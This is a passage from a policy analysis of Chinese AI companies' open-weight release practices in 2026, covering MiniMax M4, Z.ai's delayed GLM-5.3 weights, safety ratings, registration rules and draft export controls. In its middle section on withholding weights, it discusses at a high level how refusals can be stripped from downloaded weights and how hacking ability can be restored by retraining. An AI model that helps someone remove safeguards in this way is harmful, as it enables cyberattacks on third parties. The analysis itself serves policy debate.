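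Because MiniMax limits full access to domestic institutions, foreign security researchers cannot use M4's full abilities to find flaws in open-source code, even though people run that code all over the world. Foreign government testers, such as those who examined K3, would presumably have to work with the weakened version.

By 8 December, MiniMax had promised to publish M4's weights but had not done so. 爱范儿's *新王MiniMax M4突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026) reported on launch day that the company would open-source the model in a few weeks. Two days later, IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026) said that the testing firm Artificial Analysis still classed M4 as closed. Ma's article of 8 December describes MiniMax as one of the companies delaying publication. None gives an exact release date. The promised weights are presumably those of the restricted version, since publishing the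 cyber edition would defeat the purpose of vetting institutions.

MiniMax restricts access to another model, an internal one called MIM, more tightly. MIM has no public weights or API, and researchers who want access have to apply by email. On 20 November, MiniMax published research in which MIM found previously unknown weaknesses in experimental cryptographic schemes. CoinLab reports that MIM also solved 55 of 94 open puzzles in a public code-breaking challenge. The research did not break AES, RSA or the other standards in everyday use.

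The company did publish the attacks, with papers and code, as TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026) reported. Publishing the attacks but not the model is sensible, because designers can use a published attack to repair or abandon the scheme it breaks, whereas a published model would let anyone search for new attacks on other schemes.

### Delaying weights and removing abilities

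Z.ai delayed releasing the weights, and MiniMax removed some abilities from its public version. The two measures protect against different risks, and a developer can use both.

A delayed release still gives the public the whole model eventually. The delay is useful if someone can reduce the danger in the meantime, for example by fixing the flaws the model would find. It does little against a danger that will be just as great in two weeks. Knowledge useful for biological weapons is the clearest case, since nobody can build up vaccine stocks or introduce new checks on DNA orders that quickly.

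If a developer removes an ability from the weights, the public version stays safer for as long as people use it. If the ability is only hidden behind refusals, users can remove the refusals and get it back.

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, but further training raised its ExploitBench score from 24.4 to 54.4. People who download a restricted M4 will also start with an excellent coding model, and could train it on hacking tasks. Doing this well would take considerable resources. Z.ai had to build many practice environments, and MiniMax says it used 20 per cent as much compute for M4's reinforcement learning as for its initial training. A small criminal group could hardly match that effort, but a state agency might.

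Restoring M4's hacking skill would cost far less if MiniMax had taught the model to hack and then only suppressed the skill. MiniMax says it trained specialist models in 28 fields and merged them into one. If one of those models specialised in hacking, the company could have left it out of the public version, which would be more durable than training the finished model to refuse. It is unclear whether MiniMax did this, because CoinLab describes the attack abilities as "weakened", which could mean either method.

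Scores from the public version don't clearly show how thoroughly MiniMax removed M4's hacking skill. IT之家 reports that M4 scored 33 per cent on a test of work across whole software projects, ahead of the other Chinese models in the comparison, including GLM-5.4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. MiniMax may have found a way to remove hacking skill without harming ordinary programming. But the strong result could also mean that the removal was shallow, because the skills overlap heavily. A programmer who understands a flaw well enough to repair it knows much of what an attacker needs.

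MiniMax could settle much of this by publishing scores on the same hacking tests for the cyber edition, the public version, and the public version after determined retraining. A large gap between the cyber edition and the retrained public version would show that the removal had worked. Without the cyber edition's score, outsiders who test the published weights will not know how much ability MiniMax removed.

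The reductions in hacking ability that Alibaba and Tencent announced in the autumn follow a broadly similar approach. Ma adds only that the two companies have reportedly disclosed new restrictions against misuse, without naming models or giving dates or test results. The announcements are evidence that the idea has spread among large Chinese developers, but not that any of them has yet produced a strong model that is hard to retrain for attacks.

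Liu Wei of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications told Ma that companies were setting "stricter release thresholds for frontier systems" without abandoning open source. This fairly describes DeepSeek's policy but is too generous to MiniMax, because restricting one model does not establish a threshold for the next. MiniMax is already developing M4.1, according to IT之家, and it has published no rule that would let outsiders predict what it will withhold.

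### Are the companies protecting revenue?

A company that publishes its weights lets other businesses host the same model and compete on price. It can also lose customers who would rather run the model themselves. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to withhold or delay weights, and a safety explanation sounds better to the public than a commercial one.

MiniMax launched its M2.7 model in March without publishing the weights, two months after its shares began trading in Hong Kong. CIW's *MiniMax closes its weights as China's open-source era fades* (2026) called M2.7 the company's first proprietary model, said MiniMax was following Z.ai's lead, and asked whether China's open-source era was ending. MiniMax published the weights on 12 April. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI startup MiniMax open-sources self-evolving M2.7 model* (2026) reported that the company wanted to work with hardware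 and software partners to develop the wider AI industry. Outsiders can therefore infer little from a few weeks of closed weights.

Short gaps between a hosted launch and a download were already common in 2026:

| Model | Hosted access | Weights | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18 March | 12 April | 25 days |
| GLM-5.2 | 13 June | About 22 June | About 9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 26 or 27 July | 10 or 11 days |
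| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | Planned for about 28 August | About 14 days |
| MiniMax M4 | 3 December | Promised within a few weeks | Still open on 8 December |

The GLM-5.2 dates come from TensorFeed, which reported that subscribers had access on 13 June and that the weights were due the following week, and from Interconnects, which gives the release date. The Decoder likewise reported that MiniMax would publish M3's weights within ten days of offering the model through the API.

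Z.ai's safety delay was therefore only about five days longer than the gap for its previous model, and shorter than the gap for M2.7. This weakens the case that the delay was a major safety measure, because a company that normally publishes weights a week or so after launch gives up very little by waiting slightly longer and calling the delay a safety evaluation. The short delay also weakens the simplest version of the revenue explanation, because two weeks of exclusive hosting bring in limited income, and customers who wanted the free weights knew when they would get them.

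The delay also had a downside for Z.ai. Interconnects estimates that the company normally releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, and considers this speed the most important reason that Chinese developers stay close to the frontier. Even a two-week delay can therefore matter. Z.ai's business also depends less on exclusive hosting than the theory assumes. Interconnects reports that the company had reached annual revenue of about one billion dollars, helped by a strong business installing models on customers' premises.

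What a company sells on its hosted service is a more useful guide to why it withholds the weights. A company interested only in revenue would sell every customer the model's full abilities, while one worried about misuse would restrict the dangerous abilities there too, even though some customers would pay for them.

Moonshot's release of K3 gives no reason to suspect a safety motive. The company published the model on a date fixed in advance, and its new licence may protect its income from large hosts without withholding the weights. Z.ai's conduct was mixed, because it sold access to GLM-5.3 immediately but reportedly kept the sensitive exploit features for vetted partners. MiniMax's conduct fits a safety motive best, because it appears to have weakened the public version of M4 for paying users as well, and it sells no access to MIM.

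Publicity complicates even this test, because a company that announces its model is too good at hacking for an ordinary release also advertises the model. Z.ai put "Emergent Cyber Capabilities" in the title of its launch post, and Interconnects notes that benchmark scores directly affect the share prices of companies like Z.ai. A restriction can reduce a real danger and attract investors at the same time, so a commercial benefit does not prove that the danger was invented.

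Legal risk is another possible motive. In a Hugging Face post, a writer who appears to work for MiniMax defends licensing the open weights of MiniMax-H3, another of the company's models, only in certain regions while offering the API worldwide. The writer explains that a company can control compliance on a hosted service but not after others have downloaded the model. MiniMax chose to publish H3 with these limits instead of waiting for every country to clarify its rules. It therefore already treats releasing weights as a separate decision from offering an API when the law is at stake.

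The claim that MiniMax is withholding M4's restricted weights for revenue will become much less plausible if the company publishes them within a few weeks, as it promised, and much more plausible if it keeps postponing the release while selling API access and gives no safety finding to explain the delay.

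## What holds firms to these rules

A Chinese developer faces no legal penalty under its own policy for publishing weights that the policy requires it to withhold. The pledges and frameworks carry no legal penalty either, because they are all voluntary. Outside groups can criticise the company and lower its grades. Only the Chinese state could stop the upload, and its existing rules mostly serve other purposes, such as controlling the output of public chatbots and technology exports.

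### What would follow a breach

| Document | Legal status | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary promise announced by governments | Outside groups that compare promises with published policies |
| AIIA commitments | Voluntary pledge to an industry body | CAICT, which asks signatories for reports |
| Frameworks 1.0 and 2.0 | Recommendations to developers | Nobody |
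| Open-Weight Framework | Recommendations to developers | Auditors, if the developer invites them |
| DeepSeek's policy | The company's own rules | DeepSeek's ethics committee |

Suppose DeepSeek publishes the weights of Lantern, the invented model from the discussion of its policy, although its testers found no safety margin below the red line for cyberattacks. DeepSeek has broken its own rule, but few people are in a position to respond:

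- The ethics committee can demand an explanation, but it consists of DeepSeek's own staff, and some of them may have approved the release.
- CAICT has no broken promise to pursue, because the AIIA's commitments contain no threshold.
- Concordia AI helped write the red line and can say publicly that Lantern crossed it, if it has the evidence. It cannot order DeepSeek to do anything.
- DeepSeek can rewrite the policy afterwards, or leave it offline.

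Outsiders might not discover a breach by DeepSeek, since the company does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. Employees are the most likely to know, so a safe way for them to report it would be very important. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

A written rule still has some force, because customers, journalists and researchers can hold a company to a specific promise more easily than to a general assurance that it takes safety seriously. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, predicted that Chinese companies might receive independent safety ratings as they expanded abroad, and three of them now receive such ratings.

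### The AI Safety Index of summer 2026

For its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute gave a panel of seven experts evidence on nine companies. The panel graded each company from A+ to F in six areas, and the institute averaged the results. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. The table compares the three Chinese companies with Meta, which also publishes weights.

| Area | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Meta |
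|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | D+ |
| Current harms | C− | C− | D− | D− |
| Safety frameworks | D− | D− | F | C− |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D− | F | D+ |
| Information sharing | D | D | D− | D+ |
| **Overall** | **D−** | **D−** | **F** | **D+** |

Z.ai and DeepSeek had each received a D in the previous edition, while Alibaba Cloud's grade did not change. The institute's criticisms of Z.ai, for lacking a framework and relying on government guidance, applied equally to Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. The institute attributed all three ratings largely to Chinese regulation "rather than independent safety leadership".

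The panel considered Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited it with some ability to respond to incidents. Alibaba Cloud did better than expected on safety benchmarks and disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. The institute listed no progress for DeepSeek. Of the three, only Z.ai answered the institute's questionnaire, so missing evidence may have lowered the other two companies' grades.

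These grades are poor evidence of whether a company obeys a release rule. One of the 37 indicators covers protection against fine-tuning that disables safeguards, which is highly relevant to published weights, but none specifically measures whether a company withheld weights when its own policy required it. The institute also cannot verify what companies report about themselves, and it did not grade Moonshot or MiniMax.

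The institute stopped collecting evidence before Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 and before DeepSeek published its policy, so DeepSeek's F reflects the absence of a policy. The institute had urged DeepSeek to publish a full framework, and five months after the index appeared, the company posted a summary of one. The grade may have contributed, but nothing DeepSeek has said establishes this. A company with an F can't be graded any lower, but one that has improved its grade would risk losing that improvement if it broke its policy.

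### European rules as an outside reason

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. A Chinese developer that wants European customers could therefore have a reason to write a safety policy even if nobody in China requires one.

The evidence for such an effect so far concerns American companies. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as European and American deadlines approached, but it names no Chinese company. DeepSeek's policy came later and could fit the same pattern, but in its opening passage DeepSeek attributes the policy to advances in AI and research on severe risks. European law is a plausible motive for Chinese developers, but there is no direct evidence for it.

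### Registration of public AI services

Chinese law already lets regulators block the launch of a chatbot. Under interim measures issued in July 2023, developers of publicly available chatbots and image generators must register with the government. In its review, Concordia AI compared the process to licensing. The developer tests the model against a bank of questions and gives the cyberspace regulators access before launch to check its performance. Both the provincial and the national regulator must approve. By the end of 2024, 302 systems had registered.

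This is much stronger than anything in the voluntary documents, but the duty applies only to services that the public can use. As Concordia AI describes it, the duty does not cover a developer that only uploads a weight file. If another company downloads the weights and builds a public chatbot in China, that company has to register the chatbot. Someone who runs a private copy to attack a hospital does not have to register it, because they are not offering a public service.

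Most large developers launch a chatbot as well as publishing weights, so regulators may see a model before its weights are public and could informally ask the developer to withhold them. The developer would probably comply, but regulators would be relying on political influence, because the registration rules set no conditions on uploading weights.

The tests also cover different dangers. Concordia AI reported that they focused on discrimination, commercial violations and content that violates "core socialist values". A model could pass them and still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

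Regulators know about the other dangers. TC260, the standards committee whose technical document lists the risks the question bank covers, also published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. The framework, which was not a formal standard, discusses biological misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, reported on a third version in September 2026. The government could add tests for these dangers to registration, but the tests could keep dangerous weights private only if registration also covered uploads.

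A national AI law could do this more directly. In 2024, the State Council listed such a law as "under preparation", but an official in China's legislature signalled that lawmakers would move slowly and prefer to apply existing regulations flexibly. In October 2026, the newsletter was still covering drafts written by experts.

### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. Unlike the safety frameworks, the catalogue binds companies. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, but a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), says exporters had to register certain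 transfers from the day of the announcement.

The treatment of a model depends on how it reaches people abroad:

| What the company does | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Offers a model to foreign users through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Deploys a model containing restricted technology overseas | Covered, with simplified licensing for a Chinese company's own computing centres abroad |
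| Exports open-source technology | Simplified licensing |
| Shares technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| Exports the core technology of a large model trained on key sensitive national data | Prohibited |

Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports the last rule. The exemption for hosted services applies even when the model contains controlled technology, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The ministries thus distinguish hosted access from a transfer of the model, as DeepSeek's policy and the Open-Weight Framework do. Unlike those two documents, the ministries do so mainly to keep control of valuable technology, which a company that offers only an API never hands over.

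#### Whether the controls reach open weights

The exemption for public technology may not cover a developer's first upload, because the weights are not public before then. The ministries also seem to regard at least some open-source releases as exports, given the provision for simplified licensing. This view is reasonable because people abroad can download a file from a public website as easily as people in China can.

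Companies' actions that month support the same conclusion. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open-source release and overseas licensing. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) reports that MiniMax's registration covers some recent models and some it was about to release. The unreleased models may have included M4, which MiniMax launched six weeks later.

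Some developers therefore now complete a state procedure before they publish weights. The accounts of these two registrations describe no test for dangerous abilities or check on whether the developer followed its own safety policy. If DeepSeek had registered Lantern correctly but published it without a safety margin, it would have complied with the export procedure while breaking its own rule.

The controls could still cover some dangerous models. The Ministry of Commerce said it wanted to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software without human help. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities.

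If the ministries applied these entries to general-purpose models, a developer might need a licence to publish the weights of a model that is very good at finding flaws, and would be barred from publishing one that writes malicious code. That would be the closest Chinese law has come to restricting the release of weights because of a dangerous ability. But most strong coding models can do some of both, and the reports include no score or test for separating prohibited models from ordinary ones. The ministries may instead have meant specialised hacking tools, in which case the entries would not cover a model like GLM-5.3.

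The controls also come too late for GLM-5.3. Anyone could already download its weights by 22 October, when EconoTimes reported on the draft, so the technology in them is presumably public and exempt. The exemption might also help the next developer, which could argue that its model contains only technology GLM-5.3 had already made public. DeepSeek's tiers have the same weakness, since one company's release can loosen the rule for others.

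An export rule also does little to limit distribution inside China. A company could give a dangerous model's weights to hundreds of domestic organisations without exporting anything, and any of them might leak the file.

#### How strict the controls are likely to be

Official statements have been reassuring to companies. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the CCTV-linked account as telling AI companies to continue commercialisation "as usual". 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) reports the account's remark that the commerce ministry had explained what it would not control in more detail than what it would. An analyst quoted by 财联社 thought the route for general-purpose open models had become clearer, and a start-up founder said that smaller companies used to have to guess where the limits were.

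In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues more cautiously that Beijing is not cutting off open models now but is making clear that it can. Both views fit the evidence. Even if a registration procedure approves releases quickly now, officials could later use it to refuse one without building a new system.

### Proposals for tiered governance

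Some Chinese legal scholars want the state to decide which model weights developers may publish. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes two proposals that would give the state this power.

Chen Bing of Nankai University presented a scheme with three tiers in May 2026, at a roundtable convened by the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court:

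- For basic, general-purpose technology, developers would file information with a regulator.
- For strategic and frontier technology, they would have to pass a security assessment and comply with export controls.
- Core technology that bears on national security would in principle stay closed, or the developer could open it only in a limited way under strict control.

Huang Li proposes a list of models whose weights developers may not publish. The list would include any model that could help someone work out how to make the components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. The proposal is stricter and clearer than any of the industry documents, because a dangerous ability would lead directly to a ban on publishing the weights.

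Huang's criterion may be too strict to work as written. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can all find vulnerabilities, and so can many weaker models. Applied literally, the criterion would end most Chinese releases of strong open-weight models and deprive defenders of tools for repairing their own software. The government would need to specify how much help a model must give before it belongs on the list, a question the Shanghai framework left to developers.

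Neither proposal is law, but officials have discussed similar ideas with companies. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) reported that the Ministry of Commerce had been leading closed-door talks since June on restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, both open and closed. Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu took part. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models in China. According to Cheung and Wang, officials at the talks also suggested that people who leak or steal AI technology could face prosecution under the National Security Law.

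By late July, Yuyuan Tantian was explaining the reasoning behind tiers to a general audience. The October proposal adopted part of it. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) describes the exemptions and simplified procedures as a "tiered and categorized management approach". The draft's prohibited and restricted categories resemble Chen's upper two tiers, although they apply only to exports.

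The state also has reasons to use such powers sparingly. Cheung and Wang argue that open weights help China make up for its shortage of computing power and give domestic chipmakers models to optimise their chips for. Government, financial and military users can run a downloaded model offline on classified data without depending on a supplier that could cut them off. A Zhipu engineer told them that publishing today's largest models changes little for China's security, because few people have the computing power to use them at a threatening scale. That argument is weaker when attackers can rent hardware, and it concerns threats to China more than threats to anyone else.

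### Xi Jinping's speech of July 2026

Xi called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Some observers took this as a decision to back open weights whatever the risk, which would mean that no Chinese developer should expect the government to block a release.

Other parts of the speech support a different reading. Xi called for stronger risk awareness and for AI to remain secure and controllable, and he closed by urging better measures against loss of control. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that pairing development with security is a long-standing formula, which also appears in China's main regulation on generative AI. The phrase about open source comes from a 2017 national AI plan, which predates large language models,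 and it means more than publishing weights.

Webster concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two aims. This reading is more convincing because it accounts for the whole speech. It also fits well with the October proposal, which would ease procedures for open source and ban some exports. Under either reading, the speech does not set a rule, and Xi gave no level of capability at which a developer must withhold weights.

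Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop a release, by legal or other means. He infers that officials found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. An American and British government analysis found that leading Chinese models were well behind the best American ones at cyberattacks, but also that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such attacks. If officials have a risk threshold for blocking releases, K3 evidently did not reach it.

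Several developments could change their view. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen that China might find open models too dangerous to release as they approach the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, which can find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own. Webster thinks ability alone may not be enough, because an attacker also needs skill, computing power and a reason to attack China. He thinks new controls are more likely to follow a serious cyber incident traced to a Chinese model, or a demonstration that a model can help create a dangerous pathogen. Even then, officials might require developers to filter training data or strengthen refusals instead of banning release.

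Officials may also believe they have time to intervene. Chinese experts told Webster that American companies, whose models are roughly six months ahead, will probably encounter new dangers first, which would let Beijing block or modify the next Chinese release. That warning would help only if the danger appears in a leading American model before a Chinese developer publishes something comparable. If the first serious incident involves weights that are already public, the government can stop only the developer's next model.
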